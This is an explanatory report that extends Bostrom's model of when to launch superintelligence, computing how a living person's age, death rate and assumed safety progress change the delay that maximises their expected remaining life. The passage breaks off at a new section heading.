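# How Age and Health Change the AI Delay That Best Serves a Living Person

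## What does it mean for an AI delay to serve one person's interest?

The optimal timing of superintelligence is the question of when people should first make full use of an AI far more capable than themselves, given that it might kill everyone and might also cure the diseases that would otherwise kill them. Writers on AI risk usually ask this on behalf of humanity, but it can also be asked for one person. A delay gives safety researchers time to make a catastrophe less likely, which improves the odds for anyone still alive when the delay ends. But about 170,000 people die every day, by the count the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), and those who die during the delay gain nothing from a safer system or the medicine it brings. The delay that best serves a person is the one that gives them the best prospects, and its length may be very different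 for a healthy student and a hospice patient.

### The quantities involved

Launch means the moment when people put such an AI to full use. Bostrom grants that there may be no single moment, only a series of advances and deployments across the economy, but he argues that the trade-off would be similar. That seems right for the risk of dying while waiting. It is less clear for the medical benefits, because some could arrive before launch, and he accepts that an early anti-ageing therapy would justify a longer wait.

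The catastrophe probability is the chance that launch kills everyone, and it falls as safety work advances. Every later calculation uses the same base case, in which the probability is 20% today and falls by 10% of its value each year, to 18% after one year, 16.2% after two and about 7% after ten. Published estimates lie around 20%, though they don't measure quite the same thing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gave 20% in 2023 for AI turning out "catastrophic". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% for something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation. In a 2023 survey at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, once AI could outperform people at every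 task. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a study of rivalry between states, uses 15%, based on similar surveys. Several of these figures include disasters that would leave survivors, so 20% for the death of everyone is on the pessimistic side. The yearly fall of 10% has weaker support, since Bostrom labels that rate "moderate" in his tables and offers no data for it.

A person's death rate, also called the hazard, is their chance of dying per year at a given moment. In the reference mortality curve, the rate is 0.4% a year at age 50 and doubles every eight years, which roughly matches US life tables. That makes it 0.8% at 58, 1.6% at 66, 3.2% at 74 and 6.4% at 82.

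Life expectancy is the average number of years a person still has to live. If someone's death rate never changed, their life expectancy would be one divided by that rate, just as a die takes six throws on average to show its first six. The usual figure for life after a successful launch, 1,400 years, comes from this rule. Bostrom assumes medicine good enough to keep everyone at the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. He puts that rate at 0.05% to 0.08% a year, mostly from external causes such as accidents, and a rate of 0.07% gives roughly 1,400 years. Individual lifespans would vary widely around this average, with about 7% of people dying within the first century and half within about 970 years.

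He calls the figure conservative, because a superintelligent AI could also prevent accidents, infections and suicides. But it is generous in another respect, since in his model the death rate falls for everyone as soon as a launch succeeds. Choosing 1,000, 1,400 or 2,000 years makes little difference to the best timing. In each case, nearly all of a person's expected years come after launch, so the best plan is close to the one that gives them the highest chance of being alive then.

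The best delay for one person is the wait before launch that maximises their expected remaining life, adjusted for quality of life where stated. In the base case, waiting a year lowers the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 18%. The chance of dying during that year is 0.4% for a 50-year-old and about 6.5% for an 82-year-old, so if only expected years count, the 50-year-old should wait and the 82-year-old should not. As the 50-year-old ages, their death rate rises while each further year of safety work removes less risk, until waiting no longer increases their expected remaining life. The catastrophe probability at that point is their launch-now threshold, below which further delay does not help them.

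### Whose interest?

Which launch date is best for one person is a different question from which date is best for everyone now alive. There can be only one launch date, so an answer for everyone has to add up or otherwise weigh conflicting interests. A still wider question also counts the generations who will be born only if humanity survives. Philosophers call this wider standard impersonal, and they call a view person-affecting if it counts only people who exist or will exist anyway.

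The wider, impersonal standard can completely change which delay is best. Extinction would deprive a living person of some decades of ordinary life and a chance at centuries more. On the impersonal view, it would also prevent every life that might have followed, a far greater loss than a delay of a few decades would cause. Bostrom showed in 2003 that by this standard even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets the impersonal view aside, and a note at the top of its web version says that other important factors would also affect which timeline is best all things considered.

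This report considers the interests of living people, individually and as a group. It uses "interest" narrowly, to mean how long a person can expect to live and, in some versions, how well. A grandmother may want a later launch than the one that best protects her own life, because her grandchildren have time to wait. The shorter delay still serves her interest best in this sense, even if she would vote for the longer one.

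### Where the question came from

The idea that living people have a stake in faster AI development predates any model of it. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains that a person-affecting view favours speed because people alive today are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology might save them. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the dangers of waiting against the one-off danger of launch. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could become a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and he observed that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles.

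In a September 2023 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Brad West imagined a choice between launching AI today with a 50% risk of extinction and launching it in 70 years with a 1% risk. He argued that a 55-year-old who thinks only of themselves might sensibly launch today, because the alternative is another 15 to 50 years of ordinary life and then death. He found launching today abhorrent from an altruistic standpoint.

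The arithmetic supports him about the 55-year-old. If success brings 1,400 more years of life, a 50% chance of it is worth 700 expected years. On the reference mortality curve, a 55-year-old can expect about 26 more years and has practically no chance of reaching 125, so waiting 70 years for the safer launch leaves them with only those 26. Waiting is better for a ten-year-old, who has a 54% chance of living to 80. The safer launch has a 99% chance of success, so it gives the child about 746 expected years. Adding the 64 or so years they live on average during the wait brings the total to about 810, compared with 700 from the 50% chance.

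Two dates are too few, however, to find anyone's best delay. Suppose the risk falls from 50% to 1% at a steady rate, which works out at about 5.4% of its value each year. The 55-year-old then does best to wait about 13 years. By that time the risk has fallen to 24%, the chance of still being alive is 86%, and the expected total is about 930 years. The coin flip beats a 70-year wait, but a moderate wait beats the coin flip comfortably. (These are West's risks, which start far higher than the 20% of the base case.)

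Two months after West, on 2 November 2023, a user named "disturbance" published *Saying the quiet part out loud* (2023) on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. The post defends the wish that AI arrive at the last moment when the author and the people close to them would still be alive, a wish the author had never encountered in anyone else. Because that moment depends on life expectancy, the author saw a conflict between age groups over a cut-off date that would leave some people behind. The author also noted that the wish fits badly with concern for future civilisation but rather well with how most people behave, since they value their own and their families' lives far above those of distant strangers.

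The pseudonymous forum post *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* simulated the future of its author, who was born in 2001 and lived in the United States. The simulation combined US death rates by age, forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive (with a median of 2034) and the author's own estimate of the danger at each date. The author died from AI in 35% of the simulated futures, died from something else before AI arrived in 10%, and lived to see ageing solved in 43%. People born earlier were more likely to die before AI arrived.

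This simulation included two steps that Bostrom's model leaves out. It assumed only an 80% chance that anyone would solve ageing after a safe arrival, and that the work would take five years on average. A reader objected that even five years was far too short, because experiments on ageing need people to age. Such a lag matters most to the old. On the reference mortality curve, about a third of 82-year-olds die within five years, so many would not live to get the treatment. The lag reduces what they stand to gain from launch, but it also makes an early launch more urgent, because the later the launch, the higher their death rate while they wait for treatment.

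The author also warned against reading the result as a reason to hurry, arguing that one person can improve their own odds more by working on AI safety or living healthily than by trying to bring AI forward. That is fair, and it means that knowing which launch date would serve a person best does not tell that person what to do.

### Risky surgery

Bostrom's 2026 working paper gave the question a full model and an analogy that has shaped the argument since. Critics of AI development had compared it to Russian roulette. He thinks this is misleading because someone who refuses to play roulette stays safe, while someone who forgoes superintelligence still dies, usually within a few decades. He instead compares the choice to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but gradually rising daily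 risk of a fatal heart attack. Bypass surgery carries a much greater risk of death during the operation but, if it works, gives the patient many more years in better health. The patient may also postpone surgery in the hope of finding a more skilful surgeon, but must live with the disease in the meantime. In this analogy, safety work corresponds to the better surgeon and ageing to the disease.

The analogy shows why the patient's condition should affect the date. It fits less well because surgeons operate on one consenting patient at a time, while a launch would affect everyone at once, including people who are in no hurry. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström (2026) argues that nobody should take such a step without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also objects to leaving out future generations,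 and regards the promise to treat them in later work as a way of escaping responsibility for a reckless conclusion. These objections concern who may decide and whether anyone should act on a calculation about living people alone, not whether the calculation is right about what would lengthen those people's lives.

Bostrom makes a qualitative claim about how the best launch date differs between people. He writes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer earlier launch dates than people who are comfortable and secure. His reasons are that people with high death rates are less likely to survive a wait, and that people whose lives are bad now have less to lose if launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. He adds that people's stated wishes may not follow this pattern, since they differ in how dangerous they think AI is and in whom else they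 care about.

He also denies that the paper supports any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose the launch date, and an attempt to pause could push the work into secret or military programmes or become a permanent ban. These side effects might outweigh the gain from better timing. The closest he comes to advice is the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pausing briefly before full use.

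His tables give everyone the same death rate, 2.5% a year, which corresponds to the 40 years that the average person alive today has left. They therefore don't quantify the claim about age and health. The figures for particular ages and illnesses in the following sections are new calculations from his formulas, using the reference mortality curve instead of that single rate, and should not be attributed to him.

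## How long should a person with a constant risk of death want to wait?

Bostrom's model assumes a person has the same death rate every year until launch. Real death rates rise with age, so the model can't give the best launch date for a particular 50-year-old. It is still the place to start, because with a constant rate the best delay has a short formula, which shows how it depends on facts about the person.

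### Launch now or never

In the simplest version, the choice is between launching today and never launching. Bostrom gets the average person's 40 remaining years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding the result. A successful launch gives this person 1,400 years, and a failed one gives them nothing. If x is the catastrophe probability, launching lengthens their expected life when

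(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The 97% figure drew a lot of criticism when Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong. He replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation leaves out how the benefits are distributed and whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth. He included it because he had seen opponents of AI claim or hint that even much smaller risks would shorten people's expected lives. The limit also depends heavily on the assumption that AI would end ageing. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the 40 years a person would otherwise have left, the limit would drop to 33%.

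In the now-or-never version, the acceptable risk differs little from person to person. Someone with 20 years left gains from an immediate launch at any risk below 98.6%, and someone with 80 years left gains at any risk below 94.3%. Both thresholds are high because the years each person stands to lose are few compared with 1,400. Large differences between people appear only when they can also choose to wait.

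### Adding time

The full model needs five quantities:

- t is the number of years from now until launch.
- m₀ is the person's death rate before launch. With 40 years left it is 1/40, or 2.5% a year.
- m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year.
- p₀ is the catastrophe probability today, 20% in the base case.
- r is the speed at which that probability falls. A fall of 10% over a year corresponds to r = −ln(0.9) = 0.105, slightly more than 0.10 because the fall compounds during the year.

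The chance that the person is still alive at launch is e^(−m₀t), and the catastrophe probability by then is p₀e^(−rt). Their expected remaining life is therefore

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

The first term counts the years they live while waiting. The second multiplies their chance of reaching launch by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The table applies the formula to a person with 40 years left, in the base case.

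| Delay | Chance of being alive at launch | Catastrophe probability at launch | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% | 1,120.0 years |
| 8 months | 98.3% | 18.6% | 1,120.8 years |
| 2 years | 95.1% | 16.2% | 1,117.9 years |
| 5 years | 88.2% | 11.8% | 1,094.3 years |
| 10 years | 77.9% | 7.0% | 1,023.1 years |
| 20 years | 60.7% | 2.4% | 844.2 years |

The best delay is the point where waiting a little longer stops adding to this total. Waiting another year is better if the yearly fall in the catastrophe probability exceeds the person's chance of dying that year multiplied by the chance that launch would succeed. The chance of success matters because a person who dies while waiting loses only what the launch would have given them, and the launch might have failed. Strictly, the loss from waiting is smaller by m₁, because the person also lives through the extra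 year, but this correction is only 0.07 percentage points.

At the start of the base case, the catastrophe probability is falling by about 2.1 points a year. The loss from waiting is the chance of dying times the chance of success, 2.5% × 80%, or 2.0 points a year, so waiting is slightly better than launching. A year later the probability is falling by only 1.9 points a year, while the loss from waiting has risen to 2.05 points, or 1.98 after the correction. The person would have done better to launch before then.

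Solving for the point of balance gives the launch-now threshold, p*, and the best delay, t*:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀ / p*)

If p₀ is at or below p*, the best delay is zero. In the base case, p* is 0.0243 / 0.1304, or 18.6%. The best delay is then 9.49 × ln(0.200 / 0.186), or 0.67 years (about eight months).

Waiting those eight months raises the person's expected life only from 1,120.0 years to 1,120.8, and waiting two years would lower it by only about three years from that peak. A reader of Bostrom's post showed that someone willing to give up a tenth of their expected life for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years instead of eight months. By then the catastrophe probability would be about 6%. Expected life falls slowly with delay, so a modest concern for people outside the model can postpone the preferred date by years.

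If the model's best delay is three years today, it won't still be three years next year, provided safety work continues. The same reader suspected that it would be, because the living would still have 40 years left on average, and that the delay would therefore never end. But the threshold depends on m₀, m₁ and r, which don't change with the calendar, while the probability of catastrophe keeps falling towards it. In the base case, that probability is 18% after one year, already below the threshold for someone with 40 years left.

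Bostrom raises a more serious version of the worry. If the people who control launch are never very old or very sick, each new group of them may have its own reasons to postpone. The formula implies that this could happen in the extreme case where a committee always consists of people in their early twenties. Their death rate is already close to m₁, so their threshold is close to zero, and such a committee could put off launch again and again.

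### Earlier and parallel versions of the rule

As Bostrom acknowledges, Binder had published a timing model of this kind in 2021. In that model, the danger of waiting is that humanity may go extinct from some other cause, such as nuclear war. The best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success equals the background extinction rate. If life after a successful launch were endless (m₁ = 0), Bostrom's threshold would become m₀ / (m₀ + r), which is Binder's threshold with a personal death rate in place of the extinction rate.

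With a background extinction rate of 0.1% a year and the same 10% yearly improvement in safety, humanity as a whole should wait until the catastrophe probability is just under 1%. A person with 40 years left faces a yearly risk of death 25 times as large and, on the same assumption of endless life, should wait only until the catastrophe probability falls to about 19%. This difference explains Binder's remark that selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than humanity should.

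*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies a similar test to an AI laboratory deciding whether to pause for a month. The pause is worthwhile if the protection that month's research gives to later development outweighs the danger, during the month, from the systems the laboratory already has. In one worked case, a 12-month pause counts as about seven and a half effective months and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The test leaves out ageing, but it has the same structure, weighing a risk that delay reduces against one that continues during the delay.

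### People with more or fewer years left

The figures below are new calculations from Bostrom's formulas, using the base case and changing nothing but m₀.

| Expected years left | Death rate per year | Launch-now threshold | Best delay | Yearly fall in risk needed before any delay helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.0% | 31.7% | None | 17.8% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 23.5% | None | 12.2% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.2% |
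| 50 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 2.5 years | 7.4% |
| 60 | 1.7% | 13.1% | 4.0 years | 6.1% |
| 80 | 1.25% | 10.0% | 6.6 years | 4.5% |

If launching today carries a 20% risk, anyone who can expect to live less than about 37 more years should want an immediate launch, and anyone who can expect to live longer should want some delay. A person who can expect 20 more years would want to wait only if today's risk were above 31.7%.

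People with more time left also gain more from a launch on their preferred date. Waiting 6.6 years instead of launching at once adds about 47 years to the expected life of someone with 80 years left. The gain is about 22 years for someone with 60 years left, and the ten months mentioned earlier for the person with 40.

These figures assume that a person's risk of death never changes. A real person with 60 years left is young, so their risk is much lower than 1.7% this year and much higher later in life, which makes the best delay considerably longer.

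The last column shows how much the best wait depends on the assumed pace of safety work. For the person with 40 years left, the base-case rate of 10% a year is barely above the 9.2% at which waiting starts to help. Their best wait is zero at 9%, 1.8 years at 12% and 2.7 years at 15%. No data support the 10% rate, so the best wait for an average person could easily be zero or a few years instead of eight months. The order of the rows doesn't depend on the assumed pace, because a higher death rate always raises the threshold.

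### Why very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch

In the model, the best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, a year of waiting reduces the risk by less than the person's chance of dying that year, so they should launch right away. If progress is very fast, waiting is well worth it, but the risk soon falls to the threshold for launching, so the wait is short.

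For a person with 40 years left and a 20% risk today, Bostrom finds no reason to wait if the risk falls by 1% a year or less. The best delay is eight months if the risk falls by 10% a year, 2.6 years at 50%, 1.3 years at 90%, and about nine and a half months at 99%. By his formula, the best delay for this person is longest, at about 3.3 years, when the risk falls by roughly 24% a year.

A long delay is best only when the risk is high today and progress in reducing it is slow but not zero. At a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, the best delay is 9.4 years. At a 95% risk and 1% yearly progress, it is 31.4 years. This figure is misprinted as 14.3 in the paper's table. A reader found the error by recomputing the table, and the formula confirms the correction. If the risk were 99% and there were no progress, launching would never be worthwhile, because a 1% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected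 14 years, fewer than the 40 the person can already expect.

A low threshold also doesn't mean a low risk at launch. If the risk is 50% today and progress cuts it by 5% a year, the best plan is to wait just under nine years and launch when the risk is still 32%, which gives an expected life of 774 years. The arithmetic is correct, so anyone who thinks a 32% chance of killing everyone is intolerable is rejecting the standard the model uses.

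### Discounting and quality of life

Some people care less about years in the distant future, and years after launch may be better than years before it. The general form of the threshold allows for both:

p* = (m₀ + d − q₀/V) / (m₀ + d + r), where V = q₁ / (m₁ + d)

Here d is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a person marks down future years simply because they are later. The weights q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after launch. V is the total value of a successful launch to someone alive to see it, measured in discounted, quality-adjusted years. If d is zero and both weights are 1, q₀/V equals m₁ and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The best delay follows from p* in the same way.

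With a discount rate of 3% and life equally good before and after launch, the threshold for a person with 40 years left falls to 15.1% and the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life is twice as good after launch, at the same discount rate, V doubles, the threshold rises to 24.7%, and the person should launch at once. Discounting can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how much better life becomes.

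However large V grows, the threshold can't exceed (m₀ + d) / (m₀ + d + r), which is 19.2% for this person without discounting. Even if AI could give them an endless, perfect life, they would want to wait almost five months in the base case, because the more valuable that life is, the more reason they have to make sure they get it.

In the simple version, at a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, replacing 1,400 years of life with endless life shortens the best delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1. This answers a reader who, in the discussion of the paper, thought that the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary and that a million or a billion years would have made immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. Bostrom admitted that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, and replied that his later versions, which include discounting and diminishing returns to extra years, avoid that result.

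### When most of the safety gains come early

The constant rate of safety progress is the model's least realistic assumption after the constant death rate. Bostrom expects progress to speed up sharply once there is an AI that could be launched, because researchers can then study the actual system. They can run it under restrictions, probe how it fails and use its abilities to help with safety work. He calls this a "safety windfall" and expects it to run out as researchers solve the easier problems.

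He divides the time after the capability arrives into four stages, with the risk falling at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. This version also assumes a 3% discount rate, a doubling of quality of life after launch, and a moderately diminishing value of extra years.

If the capability existed today and the initial risk were 20%, the best pause would be 1.3 years. At a risk of 5% it would be 3.6 months, and at 1% the best choice would be no pause. Across the eight scenarios, which differ in how far away the capability is and how fast safety improves, the best pause at an initial risk of 20% ranges from zero to 1.3 years. Longer pauses, of up to 6.3 years, appear only when the initial risk is 50% or more.

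The same few delays recur because they mark the ends of stages. The 70% stage ends at 3.6 months, the 25% stage at 1.3 years, and the next stage at 6.3 years. Each stage has its own threshold, which is low while progress is fast and jumps when progress slows. So if a person should still wait on the last day of a fast stage, it may be best for them to launch on the first day of the next, slower one.

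The early gains also bring people's interests closer together. Suppose the risk is 20% when the capability arrives, and only expected years of life count. By the threshold formula, applied to each stage, anyone with more than about 29 years left should wait at least the full 1.3 years, and people with between about 21 and 29 years left should launch during the 25% stage. With steady progress, someone with 20 years left wouldn't wait at all, while someone with 80 years left would wait 6.6 years. With the early gains, the first should wait 3.6 months and the second between 1.3 and 1.7 years, depending on how fast progress is in the third stage. Even a person with five years left should accept a pause of about three months, because the risk falls so fast in the first weeks that hardly anyone would die soon enough to lose by waiting.

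That agreement depends on the windfall, and the stage lengths and rates are illustrative rather than measured. The windfall is somewhat plausible, because engineers usually learn more from a working machine than from its plans. But the gains might be smaller if the system is hard to study or behaves differently under restrictions than in full use.

The windfall also changes what a person should want before the capability exists. Bostrom considers a case in which the capability is five years away by default, with the risk falling by 5% a year in the meantime. If the risk today is 20% and people could choose the pace, the best plan in his model would be to get the capability immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Launch would come 3.7 years earlier than if they waited the five years and launched without a pause. This is why he prefers a fast approach and a late pause. However, the calculation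 counts lost time for safety work as the only drawback of speed. It leaves out the possibility that a rushed project also builds a more dangerous system, which would shrink the advantage.

The death rate could also change while people wait. Weaker AI systems might raise it by spreading the means to make biological weapons or helping to start a war. If the death rate doubled once the capability existed, the 1.3-year pause at a 20% risk would shrink to 6.6 months. New medicine might instead lower the death rate before launch. Bostrom finds that even if it fell all the way to the post-launch level, the pause at a 20% risk would still be 1.3 years, because the fast gains end at the same moment as before. But at a 50% risk, the pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3.

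### When nobody knows the risk

All these versions assume that people know the probability of catastrophe. In another version, Bostrom supposes that when the capability arrives, the true risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a safety test each time their work has cut the remaining risk by another 20%, and the chance that the system fails the test equals the risk at that moment. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing.

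Not knowing that a system is safe makes people wait longer to launch it. In the scenario where the capability exists today and the third stage brings 5% yearly progress, someone who knew that the risk was 1% would launch at once, while someone who had to find out would wait 1.4 years on average. Tests can move the average launch in either direction. With 5% progress, they delay it from 3.9 years to about 5 and cut the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. With 10% progress, they bring it forward from 6.3 years to 4.2, at a slightly higher risk, because people no longer hold back a system that keeps passing its tests.

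The tests in this version are good at picking out a terrible system, but Bostrom notes that they usually can't tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. With steady progress, everyone with about 37 to 80 years left has a launch-now threshold between 10% and 20%, so such tests would rarely show which of these people should already want to launch.

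## How does the best delay change with age?

Death rates rise steeply with age, so an old person loses much more than a young person by waiting for a safer launch. When the model accounts for this, the best delay in the base case is about 24 years for a 20-year-old, 9.5 years for a 50-year-old, and zero for anyone over about 72.

### A death rate that rises with age

Among adults, the death rate grows by roughly the same percentage with each year of age. This pattern is called the Gompertz law, and McCarthy (2025) takes it as the starting point for a study of old-age mortality in industrialised countries. The reference mortality curve follows it. At age a, the death rate is

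h(a) = 0.4% × 2^((a − 50) / 8)

which rises by about 9% a year. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, give the newest official figures to check it against.

| Age | Chance of dying within a year, reference curve | Chance of dying within a year, US 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03% | 0.07% |
| 30 | 0.07% | 0.13% |
| 40 | 0.18% | 0.22% |
| 50 | 0.42% | 0.39% |
| 60 | 0.99% | 0.88% |
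| 70 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 80 | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 90 | 12.5% | 13.8% |

The curve is close to the real chance of dying at 50 and 60, but more than a quarter too high at 70. At 20 and 30 it gives only about half the real figure, because many deaths at those ages come from accidents and other external causes that have little to do with ageing. The official table applies the death rates of 2024 to a whole imagined lifetime, so it leaves out any future progress in medicine.

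### The same rule at every moment

The rule from the constant-rate model still works, with the person's death rate at the time in place of the constant one. How high their death rate would climb in later decades doesn't matter, since a successful launch would replace all those later rates with the post-launch rate of 0.07%. The launch-now threshold therefore depends on the person's current age:

p*(a) = (h(a) − m₁) / (h(a) + r)

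In the base case, the threshold is 0.9% at age 40, 3.0% at 50, 7.7% at 60, 17% at 70 and 33% at 80. Below age 30 it is zero, because the curve puts the death rate of people that young below the rate they would face after launch. They lose nothing by waiting, however small the remaining risk. (On the official US rates, this is true only up to age 20.)

As a person ages, their threshold rises while safety work lowers the catastrophe probability. The best launch date is when the two meet. The table gives new calculations from Bostrom's formulas. Its last column uses official 2024 US mortality rates instead of the reference mortality curve.

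| Age now | Best delay | Age at launch | Catastrophe probability at launch | Chance of living to launch | Best delay on official US rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.1 years | 44 | 1.6% | 97.6% | 23.4 years |
| 30 | 19.0 years | 49 | 2.7% | 96.6% | 19.3 years |
| 40 | 14.1 years | 54 | 4.5% | 95.4% | 14.8 years |
| 50 | 9.5 years | 60 | 7.3% | 94.3% | 10.1 years |
| 60 | 5.1 years | 65 | 11.7% | 94.1% | 6.0 years |
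| 70 | 10 months | 71 | 18.2% | 98.0% | 2.2 years |
| 80 | None | 80 | 20.0% | 100% | None |

For the 30-year-old, the risk starts at 20% and is falling by 2.1 percentage points a year, while they lose nothing by waiting. At 40, the risk is 7.0% and falling by 0.73 points a year, and their death rate is 0.17%. Multiplying that death rate by the 93% chance of a successful launch gives 0.16 points, and subtracting a small correction of 0.07 points for the year they live through leaves a loss of 0.09 points from waiting another year. This is less than the 0.73-point fall in risk, so they should keep waiting.

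After 19 years, at age 49, the launch risk is 0.20 × 0.9^19, or 2.7%, and it is falling by only 0.29 points a year. The death rate is 0.37%, so another year of waiting loses 0.37% × 97.3% − 0.07%, or 0.29 points. This equals the fall in risk, so waiting longer no longer helps. The person has a 96.6% chance of living to 49 and a 97.3% chance of surviving the launch. The combined chance is 94.0%, which gives an expected 1,316 years after launch. Adding the roughly 19 years lived while waiting brings the total to 1,335, compared with 1,120 from an immediate launch.

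Most of that gain comes early. A ten-year delay would already give the 30-year-old about 1,298 years, so having a long delay matters more to them than its exact length.

The best delay shrinks by a little under half a year for each year of age. Someone a year older starts with a threshold about 9% higher, so the risk has less far to fall before the two meet. The risk falls by about 10% a year while the threshold rises by about 9% a year, so closing that 9% difference takes only about half a year.

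A 20-year-old loses little by waiting 24 years, because most of the deaths in their generation will come later. *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers Who Attain Age 20* (Maleh, Yaw and Bosley, 2026) projects that an American worker who turns 20 in 2026 has a 13% chance of dying before normal retirement age, which is about 45 years away. For men, the chance is 17%.

Up to about age 60, the best delay is much the same under the official rates as under the curve. Beyond that, the official rates give somewhat longer delays, and the age at which waiting stops helping rises from 72 to 75. Sex makes a larger difference. With the male and female rates that Arias and colleagues publish, the best delay is 4.9 years for a 60-year-old man and 7.3 years for a 60-year-old woman.

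Death rates differ even more between ethnic groups. Among Americans aged 50 to 55, about 1.2% of American Indians and Alaska Natives die each year, compared with 0.2% of Asian Americans, a difference as large as 20 years of ageing would make. A rough calculation from the five-year figures puts the best delay for a 50-year-old at about five years for American Indians and Alaska Natives and 15 years for Asian Americans. Age matters in this model only as a predictor of the death rate, and it can be a poor predictor.

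### Why 19 years instead of eight months?

The constant-rate formula gave a best delay of eight months for the average living person, who is a little over 30. It is odd, then, that the best delay for a 30-year-old on the reference curve is 19 years.

Life expectancy accounts for a small part of the gap. The 30-year-old on the curve has about 49 years left, for which the constant-rate formula gives a best delay of 2.4 years. The rest comes from when the deaths happen. A 40-year-old on the curve can expect almost exactly 40 more years, the same as Bostrom's average person, yet their best delay is 14 years. At a constant 2.5% a year, 22% of people die within ten years. On the curve, only 2.6% of 40-year-olds do, because nearly all of their risk comes in their seventies and later. A launch in their fifties would be in time to remove that risk.

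Bostrom's tables use a constant death rate of 2.5%, which on the reference curve is the rate for a 71-year-old, whose best delay is five or six months. The tables therefore treat the average person as 71 until the day of launch, and so understate the best delay for most people now alive. Higher death rates in poorer countries narrow the difference, but they would have to be many times higher to remove it for people in their thirties.

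No published model seems to give a best launch date for each age. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of how the danger of dying affects people's patience, also uses the same death rate for all ages. It finds that parents' care for their children can partly make up for the parents' own deaths, but not for human extinction. An old person with children may therefore have less reason to hurry than these calculations suggest.

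*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) comes closer because it gives each generation its own death rate, which falls as science advances. It assumes that a 12-month pause in science sets health progress back by about seven months. But it evaluates faster science for the population as a whole, so it gives no separate answer for the young and the old. The forum simulation of one young American's future used death rates by age, but it did not determine which launch date would be best for that person.

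### If safety work slows down

The long delays for young people depend on safety work continuing to progress at 10% a year for two decades or more. The next table varies this assumption in four ways and keeps the rest of the base case the same. The last column uses the four stages from Bostrom's version with large early gains, sets progress in the third stage at 10% a year, and assumes that the capability already exists.

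| Age now | 10% a year (base case) | 5% a year | 20% a year | 10% for ten years, then no progress | Large early gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.1 years | 27.9 | 18.4 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| 30 | 19.0 | 21.3 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 11.7 |
| 40 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| 60 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 70 | 0.9 | None | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 80 | None | None | 0.1 | None | 0.3 |

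Slower progress widens the gap between the best delays for younger and older people. At 5% a year, the best delay for a 20-year-old is almost four years longer than in the base case, while the age at which waiting stops being beneficial drops from 72 to 64. Faster progress narrows the gap.

If safety progress stops after ten years, the age differences among younger adults almost disappear. The risk then stays at 7% however long people wait, so everyone between about 21 and 49 does best to launch as soon as progress stops. The 19-year delay for a 30-year-old is therefore an upper estimate for anyone who expects safety research to stall. The figures for people over 50 hardly depend on what happens after the first decade.

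Large early gains have the opposite effect on the very old, who should now wait a little. An 80-year-old's death rate is 5.4% a year. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, waiting lowers their chance of living to see a safe launch by about 4.3 points a year, because they may die first. But in the first weeks after the capability arrives, the risk of catastrophe is falling at 24 points a year, which easily justifies the wait. The fast stage ends after 3.6 months with the risk at 13.9%. From then on the risk falls by only 4.0 points a year, less than the 4.7 points lost to the chance of dying, so the 80-year-old should launch at that point. On the same assumptions, even a 90-year-old should wait those 3.6 months.

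In this version, long delays are no longer best for middle-aged people, because the easy safety gains are used up within a few years. The best delay for a 20-year-old is still two decades, because their death rate is so low that even safety progress of 2% a year is worth waiting for.

### An argument about being 25

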